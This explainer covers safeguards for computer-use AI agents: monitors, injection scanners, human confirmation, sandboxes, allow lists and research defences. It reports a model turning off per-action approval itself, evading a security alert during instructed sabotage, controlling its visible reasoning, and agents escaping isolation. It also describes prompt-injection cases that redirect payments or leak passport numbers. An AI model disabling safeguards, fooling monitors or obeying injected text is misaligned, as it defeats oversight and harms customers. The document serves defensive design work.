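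The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't hold each action for approval. OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. For example, an agent might finish a short booking before the monitor can stop it. The monitor is better suited to long jobs, where it can interrupt an agent partway through copying customer files.

Coverage also depends on the developer's choices. The monitor works with the Responses API, which OpenAI's guide uses for computer use. It should therefore cover code execution there even without pending safety checks. But if requests arrive without a lasting link to earlier ones, OpenAI can check them only individually. It can still send alerts, but it can't piece the session together or pause it automatically. OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor to its Chat Completions API, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time.

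Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran Astra and Sol in a simulation of 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, and used a monitor to check the runs. The monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one Astra run, the user had asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions without asking, which shows that an agent can sometimes switch off a safeguard itself.

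Reading the model's reasoning may become less useful. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning with less evidence of what it is doing, and it can better control that text when told to. When its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, it followed instructions about how to write it 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out hidden sabotage, a sensitive monitor with access to the full record detected nearly all of it. However, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that OpenAI's production system uses to call in its security team.

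These were deliberate attempts to make the model evade detection, so they are weak evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. But they show why a monitor needs to see actions as well as reasoning. The actions were the better evidence in the sabotage test, and OpenAI expects them to reveal most highly destructive behavior.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a very accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a firm's agents take 100,000 screenshots, 10 of which contain an injection, and the scanner catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean screenshots. It would flag about 1,000 clean screenshots and about 10 that contain an injection.

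It will catch about 10 attacks. It will also flag 1% of the 99,990 clean screenshots, which is about 1,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is therefore:

(0.99 × 10) ÷ (0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 99,990) ≈ 1%

Only about one in a hundred of the scanner's alarms is a real attack, even though it classifies about 99% of screenshots correctly. Overall accuracy is misleading here because attacks are rare. A scanner that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.99% of screenshots correctly.

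Improving the catch rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the result. Fewer false alarms would make a large difference:

| Clean screenshots wrongly flagged | False alarms | Attacks caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

False alarms also add up within a task. If a flight booking takes 30 screenshots and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 26% of bookings will have at least one. For an office task with 300 screenshots, the figure is 95%. In practice, false alarms would probably cluster on certain pages, such as a security blog that quotes an injection, so they would affect fewer tasks but recur within them.

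Session monitors have the same problem. OpenAI's monitor reserves its highest severity level for misbehavior that is part of a broader plan. This level has only been triggered by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor.

For a product that runs unattended, the effect of a false alarm depends on what the software does next. If it blocks execution, as Google's scan does, about a quarter of the bookings in this example would stop, nearly all of them because of false alarms. If it asks for approval, the booking waits until somebody arrives, and that person has to look through about a hundred alarms to find one attack. If it has the model check again, as Anthropic's scan does, a false alarm may cause only a short delay, but a convincing attack can still succeed with nobody there to notice.

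In this example, a firm that turned the scanner off in response would let through ten attacks that the scanner would have caught, and one passport leak could easily do more harm than a thousand short delays.

A slower second check can remove many of the false alarms. OpenAI similarly checks for biological, chemical and cybersecurity misuse with a fast classifier that picks out relevant conversations and a reasoning model that decides whether to block a response. In the example, if a second scanner had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to 10 and still catch 9.8 of the 10 attacks. But two models that read the same screenshot will share some mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

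An unattended product can also restrict what the agent does after an alarm without stopping it completely. For example, the travel-booking agent could continue comparing flights but leave the payment until a clerk arrives in the morning. This would work well if the booking can wait, but the customer would miss a fare that expires at midnight.

These calculations all assume that the catch rate stays at 99%, but it would probably fall against an attacker who can practice on the same product.

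### Hiding untrusted text instead of detecting attacks

Seip and colleagues built a system, SA-CUA, that avoids this detection problem by hiding text that outsiders could have written. It uses two models. A planner decides what to click, but receives only the parts of the screen that the system treats as trusted. A second model can read the whole screen but can't click or type.

A model first writes rules for each type of page or application, identifying which parts only the site's operator can change. It works from the page's structure, with the text removed, so hidden instructions can't influence the rules. During a task, software masks everything the rules don't mark as trusted. The planner might receive a hotel site's menus and buttons but none of its reviews.

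When the planner needs information from a masked area, it queries the second model for a particular type of value, such as a date or an email address, and receives a placeholder instead of the value itself. The system must verify the value against an independent source, such as the user's instruction or contact book, before the agent can use it in an important action. An email address that resembles a colleague's would fail because it isn't in the contact book. The system also blocks clicks and typing in untrusted areas.

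The table compares SA-CUA with an agent that ran the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, without these protections. Each attack had three attempts. The first two groups of attacks adapt tasks from WASP and RedTeamCUA. In the third, the attacker replaces a value the agent needs, such as a recipient's address.

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded: ordinary agent | Attacks that succeeded: SA-CUA | Tasks completed: ordinary agent | Tasks completed: SA-CUA |
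|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 from WASP | 4.8% | 0% | 81.7% | 88.9% |
| 65 from RedTeamCUA | 46.2% | 0% | 95.4% | 86.2% |
| 78 with replaced values | 43.6% | 0% | 53.4% | 50.9% |
| 36 from OSWorld, no attack | – | – | 58.3% | 30.6% |
| 99 web tasks, no attack | – | – | 90.9% | 50.5% |

SA-CUA stopped every attack, and in the attack tests it completed either nearly as many tasks as the ordinary agent or more. But in the tests without attacks, it completed a little over half as many. Most screens that an agent sees contain no attack, so for many firms the last two rows matter most. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the planner, SA-CUA again stopped every attack, and it completed 38.9% of the OSWorld tasks and 49.5% of the web tasks.

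Much of this loss comes from tasks that depend on information nobody can verify independently. Seip and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop that meets a certain condition, when the only evidence that it does is the seller's description. On 160 screens that the researchers labeled by hand, the masking never exposed free text written by outsiders, but it also hid 62% to 77% of the trusted content, depending on which model wrote the rules. In successful runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, SA-CUA used 7.5 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent, or 4.2 times with caching, which reuses earlier processing.

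The protection relies on the user's list of trusted sites and contacts being sound, and it doesn't guarantee confidentiality. The agent could still put private information in a public post without any attacker telling it to.

SA-CUA checks each task before it starts and returns it to the user if the instruction doesn't describe the necessary values well enough to verify them. At the travel firm, the instruction "Read the email and book the trip" would probably fail this check, because the route, date and price appear only in the customer's message. The clerk would have to read the email and type those details in, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

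## Asking a person to confirm

Confirmation requires a person to approve a specific action before the developer's code carries it out. This is useful because the person may be able to check something the model can't. The clerk at the travel firm, for example, can phone the customer to check that the flight is on 6 May, while the model has only an email. If the agent has picked 5 June by mistake, confirmation gives the clerk a chance to notice before the firm buys a ticket it can't return.

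Asking a person to confirm mainly protects against the model's own mistakes and, less reliably, against prompt injection. It does not prevent misuse by the person who is asked to confirm. For example, a clerk who told the agent to pay with a former customer's card will also approve the payment.

### What counts as confirmation

Users can also give permission in the original instruction, for example by telling the agent to log in to the airline's site. With this prior consent, the user agrees to a kind of action without seeing the page where it will happen.

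In a handover, the person carries out the step. Google's developer guide includes a sample function that lets the model hand control to the user, who could enter a one-time login code and then let the agent continue.

Supervision covers a stretch of work. On sites such as email, OpenAI's Operator required the user to watch and paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a similar watch mode, which stayed on for the rest of the task once the agent entered a sensitive place such as a bank account. Watch mode could detect that someone was at the computer but not whether they were paying attention.

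One product may combine all of these. The AI Agent Index, a catalog of AI agents hosted at MIT, records that ChatGPT agent could hand control to the user and needed the user's input for steps such as checking out a shopping cart. The agent could also ask for feedback and, in some cases, continue without an answer, which isn't confirmation because silence has the same effect as a yes.

### Which actions need it

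OpenAI's developer guide sorts risky actions into three levels.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user must take over | The final step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning |
| The agent must ask just before acting | Paying, sending a message, deleting data, changing who can open a file, installing software, solving a CAPTCHA |
| Permission in the original instruction can be enough | Logging in to a site the user asked to visit, uploading or renaming files, passing an age check |

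If that earlier permission is missing or unclear, the agent should ask at the time.

At the middle level, the agent should ask before it clicks "Pay", even if a clerk has clearly authorized the payment by writing "book it and pay with the firm's card". This makes sense because the clerk wrote the instruction before anyone knew the final price or which date the agent would enter.

Prior permission can also cover sharing sensitive data, but only if the user explicitly approved that particular use. OpenAI counts typing such data into a form as transmitting it, so the agent needs permission before it enters the passport number on the airline's page, even if it never presses "Submit". This precaution is sensible because a web page can read a field while someone is still typing in it. Opening a web address that contains sensitive data also counts as transmission, since the site receives the address.

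Google's automatic check sorts risky actions into seven categories, including payments and legal terms. Developers can ask to disable some of these categories. The payment category also covers regulated goods, and the file category includes sharing and deletion. Google wants the user to take over for cookie banners and privacy prompts.

The two companies' advice differs on some everyday steps, such as logging in. Google publishes sample instructions that developers can give the model, which require the user's explicit permission before logging in to any account, while OpenAI accepts permission given at the start. A firm that makes 40 bookings a day, each with its own login, would have to answer 40 more permission requests a day under Google's instructions.

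### When to ask, and what to say

OpenAI advises that an agent do as much of a task as it safely can and then pause to ask for confirmation immediately before the risky step, rather than asking at the start. The clerk can then see the actual flight, date and price on the payment page, instead of approving only a plan to book some flight to Edinburgh.

Google's sample instructions follow the same principle. The agent fills in the form or writes the message, then stops for confirmation before clicking "Send" or "Confirm Purchase". It needs separate permission to reveal a card or bank account number, so it asks for that earlier.

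The wording of the question matters as much as its timing. OpenAI wants the agent to explain the action, the risk and how it will use the data or make the change. Before sharing sensitive data, the agent should state what it will share, with whom and why.

Published examples don't always meet this standard. In one of OpenAI's examples from January 2025, a user asks Operator to delete all the emails under a label. Operator replies that it has selected the emails and is about to delete them, and asks whether to proceed. It doesn't say how many there are or whether the user could recover them. In Google's guide, the explanation in a sample confirmation request reads, in full, "Must check check-box". A clerk who saw only this wouldn't know whether checking it would accept the airline's terms or add travel insurance.

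For the Edinburgh booking, a useful question would state the route, the price, the date with the month written out, and that the ticket is non-refundable. It would also show the line of the customer's email that the date came from. If the agent asked only "Shall I complete the booking?", the clerk would have no way to notice that it had misread 6/5.

### When one turn contains several actions

Claude can return several actions in one turn, so the firm's code has to request confirmation for each one. If it requested confirmation once per turn and described only the first action, the clerk could approve ticking the box to accept the airline's terms and also trigger a purchase without knowing it.

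The code also has to handle a rejection in the middle of a batch. Anthropic's rule for a failed action is to skip the rest of the batch and report each skipped action as not executed. Claude then makes a new plan. The same rule would suit a click that the clerk rejects, because the later actions assume that the click happened.

Developers can instead limit Claude to one action per turn. This makes the check simpler to write, but every action needs its own exchange with the provider, so long tasks take more time.

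A single action can do more than its name suggests. Claude can request a key press with up to 100 repeats, so one approval of the Delete key could remove a hundred items. Google's typing action has an option to press Enter afterward, which sends the message in many chat programs. If the confirmation screen showed only "type text", the person wouldn't know that the action could also send the message. The scripts that OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra are even harder to review before approving, because one script can contain every click in a purchase, from the search page to the receipt.

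### How often models ask when they should

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 requests like those it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and a user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. In the other five, which were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, the model emailed the wrong person, ordered the wrong food, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and twice removed labels from emails in bulk.

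OpenAI reports that its safeguards, mainly confirmations, reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. It doesn't explain how it calculated this figure.

A separate test measured recall, the share of actions requiring confirmation for which the model asked for it. Across 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, Operator's average recall was 92%. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported 94% for a version of Operator built on its o3 model. That version asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test.

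ChatGPT agent scored 91.0% that July. OpenAI calls this an underestimate because the test wrongly marked many of its answers as failures. The same report gives the two Operator models scores of 90.8% and 92.1%. Both are lower than the scores in those models' own reports, so differences of a point or two between these models mean little.

ChatGPT agent did better on critical actions. It asked for confirmation before 100.0% of financial transactions and changes to permissions, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI also manually tested the agent on eight tasks in which it might easily have shared sensitive data by mistake, and the agent never shared any without asking.

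In March 2026 OpenAI changed how it trains and tests models on when to ask for confirmation. Earlier models had learned one fixed policy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 learned to follow a written policy from OpenAI for high-risk actions, plus one that the developer can set. OpenAI can now correct its own policy quickly. It ran the revised test on GPT-5.4 and older models, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) added results for a newer model in April.

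| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |

These scores aren't comparable with those from 2025, but the pattern is similar. The models nearly always ask before a payment, but they fail to ask before about one in 17 actions in the general category. If a task contains five such actions and the failures are independent, there is a 27% chance the agent takes at least one without asking.

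Recall also doesn't penalize unnecessary requests for confirmation. A model that asked before every click would score 100%, just as a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests. OpenAI checks for unnecessary confirmation requests in a separate test based on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and groups them with deceptive behavior.

### Whether people read the question

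These tests end when the model asks for confirmation, so they don't measure how often people approve or how many wrong actions they approve by mistake. This makes the 90% figure for Operator hard to interpret. If the model asks 92% of the time, confirmations alone would remove 90% of the risk only if people caught about 98% of the mistakes they were asked to confirm. Operator's other safeguards may account for part of the reduction, but catching 98% is a lot to expect of someone who has approved the last fifty requests without finding anything wrong.

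Approval fatigue is the habit of agreeing without reading after many harmless requests. Most people know it from cookie banners. OpenAI's figures can't show how strong it is among people who use these agents, but simple arithmetic shows how much it could matter. The share of mistakes that confirmation stops is the model's recall multiplied by the share that people notice when asked:

| Mistakes people notice when asked | Stopped if the model asks 94% of the time | Stopped if it always asks |
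|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94% | 100% |
| 80% | 75% | 80% |
| 50% | 47% | 50% |
| 20% | 19% | 20% |

Perfect recall would stop at most six more mistakes in every hundred. If people noticed 50% of mistakes instead of 80%, 28 more would get through. The people who answer therefore need at least as much testing as the model. A firm can do some of this testing itself by counting how often its clerks say no, measuring how long they take, or occasionally showing them a booking with a deliberate error.

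The number of questions depends on the product's design. Suppose the travel agent asks separately about logging in, entering the passport number, entering the card number, accepting the airline's terms, paying and emailing the customer. At 40 bookings a day, that makes 240 questions a day. If one booking in 200 contains a mistake, and the mistake shows up in only one question, the clerk will see 1,199 harmless questions for each one that matters.

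OpenAI advises grouping risky actions into one confirmation when they are about to happen and their details are clear, but leaving out vague future steps. The clerk's original instruction could include permission to log in, and the agent could ask once about the four steps on the checkout page. The clerk would then answer two questions per booking, or 80 a day, and one in 400 would contain the mistake. The checkout question would take longer to read, but it would show the date, name and price on one screen, where the clerk could compare them with the email.

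A more careful model can also ask more questions. OpenAI warns developers that Astra is more likely to ask the user a question when the answer could materially change the result, and that it may stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. If the model asks which of two flights the customer prefers, it is requesting information rather than permission, but the question still takes up the attention of the same clerk.

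### What the developer has to build

A provider can train a model to request confirmation, but the request reaches a person only if the developer's code delivers it. The model may attach a formal confirmation request to an action, or it may output a question as plain text. The software can treat a plain-text question as the end of the task, because the agent loop stops when the model requests no further action. Google's sample loop prints "Agent finished:" before any such text. If the model output a question about whether to pay 289 euros, a firm using that loop unchanged would see "Agent finished:" in front of it.

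Developers had a similar problem with OpenAI's preview model, which has since shut down. A developer whose program had stalled started the thread *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?* on OpenAI's forum. The model's reasoning mentioned confirming an action with the user, but there was no formal check to answer. Someone replied that they had instructed the model never to ask. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how a clumsy confirmation process can lead a developer to remove confirmation altogether.

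Sample code also often fails to ask a person to confirm. Google's placeholder handler for confirmations continues without asking anyone, so the developer has to add the question. Google's complete sample loop omits even that handler, so a firm that copied only the loop would carry out actions without checking for confirmation requests.

The starter programs in Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* automatically acknowledge every OpenAI safety check. In the Python and TypeScript versions, this is a setting that is on by default. Steel, which hosts browsers for AI agents, warns that the default is suitable for a demonstration, but that in a real product a person should approve each check. With the setting off, the program raises an error when a check arrives, so the developer still has to build a screen where someone can respond.

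Steel's code shows how little the provider controls. The program performs the click, takes a new screenshot, and only then sends the screenshot and the acknowledgment to OpenAI. OpenAI also can't tell from the acknowledgment whether a person read the warning.

These examples are for beginners, and it is reasonable to keep them short. But a missing confirmation is dangerous because it causes no visible fault. A firm will notice on the first day if its agent clicks in the wrong place, but an agent that approves its own payments will seem to work well until the first bad purchase.

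OpenAI found the same dependence when it tested the preview model for developers in March 2025. Its testers looked for sensitive tasks in which the model failed to ask for confirmation, among other problems. OpenAI concluded that the existing safeguards helped but left room for mistakes and for misuse by developers. Since GPT-5.4, developers have been able to write part of the confirmation policy, so they can be responsible for a missing request through their instructions as well as their code.

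### When the screen looks right

Suppose the customer also wants a hotel, and the hotel requires a deposit by bank transfer. Early in the task, the agent reads a message from an attacker posing as the hotel, which gives new bank details. Twenty steps later, the agent asks the clerk to approve a payment of 200 euros to the hotel for two nights in May.

The agent has asked at the right moment and stated the action clearly. The hotel, dates and amount are correct. Only the account number is false, and the clerk has never seen the real one. Reading the question more carefully wouldn't help, because the false number entered the task long before the clerk saw this screen.

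A published example from Operator shows a milder form of the problem. A user asks Operator to check their email. Operator reports an email "from you" with a link to a survey that the user supposedly asked it to complete, and asks whether to go ahead. OpenAI counts this as a mitigated injection, which is fair because the agent paused and the user can say no. But Operator's question seems to repeat the planted email's claim about who sent it. Users who remember that they sent no such email are safe, but a clerk in an office with a shared inbox might assume that a colleague had sent it.

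Under OpenAI's current guidance, an agent should also stop if something on the screen looks like an injection, tell the user what looks suspicious and ask how to proceed. This helps when the model detects a possible injection. In the hotel example, the model treats the message as genuine, so it does not warn the clerk. It also writes the question that the clerk relies on.

Seip and colleagues' remedy for replaced values is to check them against an independent source, which could also improve a confirmation. The firm's own code could look up the hotel in its payment records and show the clerk that the account number came from today's email and differs from the one used in March. The clerk would then have a reason to phone the hotel. If the firm has never paid this hotel, the code has no earlier number to compare and can only show the clerk that there is none.

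### Fewer questions, and someone to answer them

Each harmless question makes a person more likely to approve the next one without reading it, so a firm should save questions for steps that are hard to undo and that the person can judge. A clerk can check that a flight leaves on the right day, but asking a clerk to accept twelve pages of airline terms mostly shifts the blame to the clerk, since few clerks can judge those terms.

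Better models strengthen the case for asking for confirmation less often. OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions, in realistic browsing and office settings. When a model makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of the confirmation requests are for harmless actions, so a firm that uses a careful model could drop many minor requests and keep the one before payment.

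Cutting too many confirmation questions is risky. The general category, where models most often fail to ask, contains actions that seem minor until they go wrong. For example, OpenAI counted removing labels from emails in bulk among Operator's five worst mistakes. A firm should look at its own agent's errors before deciding which questions to cut.

Confirmation also requires someone to be available. If nobody is there, the software can wait or give up, but treating silence as approval removes the safeguard. An agent that follows OpenAI's three levels can't complete a purchase unattended, because the user has to approve a payment when it is about to be made, even if they authorized it in advance. OpenAI also wants a person involved in work on logged-in sites and in anything destructive or hard to reverse. Anthropic tells developers not to use Claude without human oversight for tasks that involve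 sensitive user information or need perfect precision.

In Codex, Astra can ask the user a question and keep working on anything that doesn't depend on the answer. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate, but OpenAI says it waits for the user on consequential decisions.

Some work needs no approval, and Anthropic suggests background research and automated software testing in trusted environments as suitable uses. However, research on the open web is risky if the agent can also read private files. An injected instruction could make it open a web address containing a passport number, which would send the number outside the firm in a single page visit. An agent that only compares fares overnight doesn't need access to the passport folder.

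## Isolation, allow lists and limited credentials

Isolation, allow lists and limited credentials restrict what the model can reach if it behaves badly, rather than making it behave better. Suppose a hidden instruction causes the travel firm's agent to try to email a customer's passport scan to a stranger. The attack fails if the agent's machine holds no passport scans and can't send email.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system uses to carry it out. A click on "Delete" does nothing in an account that can't delete anything. With computer use, the developer normally sets those permissions when connecting the model to real accounts and tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google recommend strict limits and publish starter code, but they can't easily tell from a screenshot whether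 a developer has set any limits.

### A separate place to work

Google suggests running the agent in a dedicated browser profile, a container or a virtual machine, which differ considerably in how well they isolate it. A separate browser profile has its own cookies and saved passwords, so an agent that opens the clerk's webmail finds nobody signed in. But the agent still runs on the clerk's computer, and its downloads may land beside the firm's files. A container gives the agent its own file system but shares the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so it is generally harder to break out of.

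A developer who copies the simplest sample code may get none of these safeguards. Google's setup example opens an ordinary browser on the developer's own computer, with a comment that production use needs a sandbox. Google also supplies a ready-made container, and Anthropic's reference desktop runs entirely inside one.

OpenAI publishes instructions for a stricter container, which can't reach the internet, other containers or the host's network, and which deletes its files when it stops. OpenAI tells developers not to give it access to personal files or credentials. For browsers, OpenAI recommends starting with an empty set of environment variables, the settings a program inherits from the computer it runs on, because these often include secret keys.

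An agent in that container couldn't book a flight. For tasks that need the internet, OpenAI recommends a virtual machine or another environment whose network rules allow only the necessary sites. A booking agent therefore has to run with less isolation.

Google advises starting each task from a clean state, which limits the damage further. If one customer's passport scan stays in the downloads folder, the agent can still access it when reading the next customer's email, which may contain an injection.

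Agents that write scripts need stronger isolation than agents that only request clicks. OpenAI advises running generated code in a disposable container or virtual machine, separate from the program that holds the firm's API key. It warns that some common shortcuts, such as restricting which variables a Python script can use, are not security boundaries.

Isolation can also fail: in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation got beyond the isolation that was meant to contain them.

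### Which sites the agent can reach

Google calls a blocklist of prohibited websites a good starting point and an allow list more secure. An attacker can get around a blocklist by registering a new web address, but an allow list blocks any address that isn't on it.

For the Edinburgh booking, the allow list might contain the airline's site, the firm's inbox and the page where the bank verifies card payments. In practice it would be longer, because web pages load images and scripts from other addresses. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example policy for Amazon that allows four other groups of addresses, one of them belonging to Amazon's advertising system.

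The allow list needs to apply to all network traffic. Meng and colleagues found that a browser agent blocked from opening a site directly could still reach it by searching for it and clicking the result.

A short allow list suits a firm that always books with the same few airlines. If a customer asks for a small hotel with its own website, the agent has to stop until somebody adds that site to the list. An agent that compares prices across the whole web can't use a short list, so it is safer to run it separately, without access to an inbox, payment card or customer data.

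An allow list doesn't keep injections out, because strangers can post reviews on an approved hotel site and anyone can write to the firm's inbox. The list does more to control where data can go, but data can still leave through forms on permitted sites. An injection could make the agent type a passport number into the "special requests" box of a hotel booking, where a dishonest hotel could read it.

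### Accounts, cards and passwords

A signed-in agent can do anything that the account it uses can do. If the travel firm signs it in as the owner, one wrong click could cancel another customer's flight. The firm should instead give the agent an account that can make new bookings and little else, if the airline offers one.

Many websites have only one kind of account, but the firm can still limit how much the AI spends. A single-use card capped at 300 euros would limit the loss from a fake airline site, a double payment or a prompt injection. The bank enforces the cap, so it works even if the firm's own code has a bug. The cap wouldn't help with the misread date, because a ticket for 5 June may cost the same as one for 6 May.

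The same approach works for personal data. The agent needs only one customer's passport number for this booking, so other customers' numbers can stay off the machine. Keeping old payment records off it also makes it harder for a clerk to pay with a former customer's card, though the clerk could still paste in the number from elsewhere.

In its guide, Anthropic tells developers to put the username and password in the prompt, inside labeled tags, if the agent must log in. It also warns that working in logged-in applications increases the risk from prompt injection. OpenAI, by contrast, tells developers to keep credentials out of page text and screenshots.

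OpenAI's advice is safer because a password in the prompt goes to the provider and stays in the model's input for the rest of the task. An injection could then make the model type it into the wrong page. The firm's code, or the clerk, can sign in before the model receives its first screenshot.

Once signed in, the agent can still act on the account, for example by cancelling bookings, even if the password is hidden from it. Hiding the password helps mainly where a site requires it again, such as before changing the account's email address.

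### A sample that allows one click

OpenAI's developer guide includes a small program that shows how tight these limits can be. The model has to open the pickup details on a fictional parcel page and report the locker number and code. The driver, the code that carries out the model's actions, allows only screenshots and a left click on the "Show pickup details" control.

The program also blocks every network request from the page and sends at most six requests to the model. At the end it checks that the details are open, reads them from the page itself and prints them above the model's answer.

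Even a completely hijacked model could do almost nothing here except open the intended panel or report the wrong code. The developer would notice a wrong code because the right one is printed just above.

The limit also removes most of the reason for using a model. To write it, the developer had to know which control to click and where the answer would appear, and ordinary software could click the control and read the answer. If the parcel company renamed the control or moved the details to a second page, the program would stop, although a model with more freedom could probably have continued.

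A second sample in the guide is less restrictive. The model creates a visitor badge, and the driver lets it read the page, type and click. The program approves typing only in the name field and only if the text is "Mira". A travel firm could adapt this by having the clerk enter the passenger's name and travel date, and letting the agent type only those values into the airline's form. The agent could then navigate an unfamiliar page but couldn't enter any other date, such as 5 June.

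OpenAI also has a feature called Decisions, in which the application lists complete actions and the model picks one. The developer has to know every permitted action beforehand, so Decisions would work for choosing between three fares the firm's software had already found, but not for navigating an airline site the firm had never used.

### Stopping, recording and checking a run

Anthropic's sample agent loop stops after ten turns unless the developer changes the limit, and OpenAI's sample for agents that write scripts stops after 20 responses. These limits keep an agent that is repeating itself from running up the firm's bill, but they do little to prevent harm that takes only one click. They are also much too low for long office tasks, which can take hundreds of actions.

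A limit on turns doesn't limit the number of actions, because one turn can contain a batch of clicks or a script with a loop. OpenAI's sample code stops waiting for a script after 30 seconds, but the script may keep running, so the machine that runs it has to enforce any time limit.

The firm also needs to know when a limit has ended a task early. OpenAI's sample raises an error with an instruction to inspect the last result. Anthropic's simplified loop returns the conversation in the same way whether Claude has finished or run out of turns. A firm that copied this loop would have to add a check, or it might tell a customer that a half-finished booking was complete.

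Logs help the firm find the cause of a mistake, but they don't prevent the first one. Google recommends recording both the actions the model proposes and those the application executes. If the log shows that the model proposed clicking 6 May and the application clicked 7 May, the fault is in the firm's code. The firm should store the log outside the agent's machine, where the agent can't alter it and a clean restart won't erase it. The log will contain screenshots of passport numbers, so the firm has to protect it like any other customer record.

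Checking the saved result catches some errors that no access limit would. In one OpenAI exercise, an agent types a note into a text editor and saves it, and separate code then reads the file. The version that uses a live model won't start if the note already exists, so a file from an earlier run can't be counted as a success. A booking agent needs a similar precaution because an old confirmation email can look much like a new one.

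The check also needs a date that didn't come from the model. If the model misreads 6/5 as 5 June and the firm's code compares the ticket with the date the model extracted, the two will match and the booking will pass. Comparing the ticket with a date the clerk typed would reveal the mistake. The firm will already have paid by then, but it can fix the problem before the customer gets to the airport.

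### Planning before reading

Some designs go further and keep outside text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends a simple version, in which developers extract only specific fields from outside content. At the travel firm, a model with no tools could read the customer's email and return a route, a date, a number of bags and a maximum price. A second model would make the booking using only those fields. An instruction to forward a passport scan wouldn't fit in any of the fields, but a false date could still get through.

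*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter design called CaMeL to computer use. A planning model that never sees the screen writes a complete program from the user's instruction, with branches for many things that might appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page. As it runs, the program calls a separate model that looks at the screen and returns what is there and where to click. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches.

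This design guarantees that text on the screen can't add an action to the program, as long as the user's instruction and the planner are sound. An attacker can still deceive the model that looks at the screen and so influence which branch of the program runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their tests, an advertisement disguised as a cookie banner got the agent to click it, and such attacks got past both extra checks they tried. If a booking program contains the line "pay if the price is under 300 euros", a page that displays a false price could trigger the payment.

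*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) plans one action at a time, so the planner can adapt to the page. Software first masks everything that outsiders could have written. A model that sees only the rest then writes a short program for the next action. The program fixes what to ask about the masked text and how to use the answer. If the task is to copy a customer's review into a product description, the review can supply the words but can't change which field they go into.

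The model that locates the field also works from the masked page, whereas the corresponding model in CaMeL's computer-use version sees the whole screen. Choudhary and colleagues exploited that full view in a test where the agent was supposed to upvote a post. In four of five runs, the agent downvoted a different post.

They prove that their design keeps outside text within the limits set by each short program. The proof assumes that the system has labeled all attacker-controlled text as untrusted, and they wrote the labeling rules by hand for the sites they tested. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the answers are true, so a price can still be false. Seip and colleagues' SA-CUA, which also masks untrusted text, extends the labels to files and treats anything downloaded from the internet as untrusted.

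### Enforcing rules outside the model

Other researchers let the agent read everything but check its actions against fixed rules. Such rules are hard to apply to clicks, because clicking the same point on the screen can open an email or delete it. Meng and colleagues' system, ceLLMate, therefore checks the requests that the browser sends to a website, since the request to add an item to a cart differs from the request to place an order.

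The website publishes a map that explains its requests, and the site or another trusted party writes rules based on it. A model picks the rules needed for the task using only the user's instruction, and the user confirms them. The browser extension blocks any request the rules don't allow. For the Edinburgh trip, the rules could allow one booking of up to 300 euros. Limiting the number of bookings matters because, as Meng and colleagues point out, an agent limited only to carts under $50 could check out two carts at $49 each.

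In principle, even a fully hijacked agent can't go beyond the approved rules. Meng and colleagues tested this on GitLab, a site for managing code, with 12 scripts written to carry out an attacker's goals directly. ceLLMate blocked all 12. Every script needed an operation that the rules prohibited, so the test shows that the blocking works, but not that a firm would choose good rules. If the rules allow the agent to post comments, ceLLMate doesn't check what the comments contain.

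It also depends on accurate maps, which websites don't currently provide. The researchers wrote GitLab's by hand. Until airlines publish their own, the travel firm would have to write and update the maps itself, and the protection would not cover anything they left out.

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, a system whose rules for an agent depend on what the user is trying to do. A context space is a set of rules for one application, organized by function and by the user's purpose. If the user asks to clear out temporary files, the agent may delete only old files in temporary folders. If the user asks to remove a particular file, the agent may delete only that file. CSAgent checks these conditions before each action through a service in the operating system.

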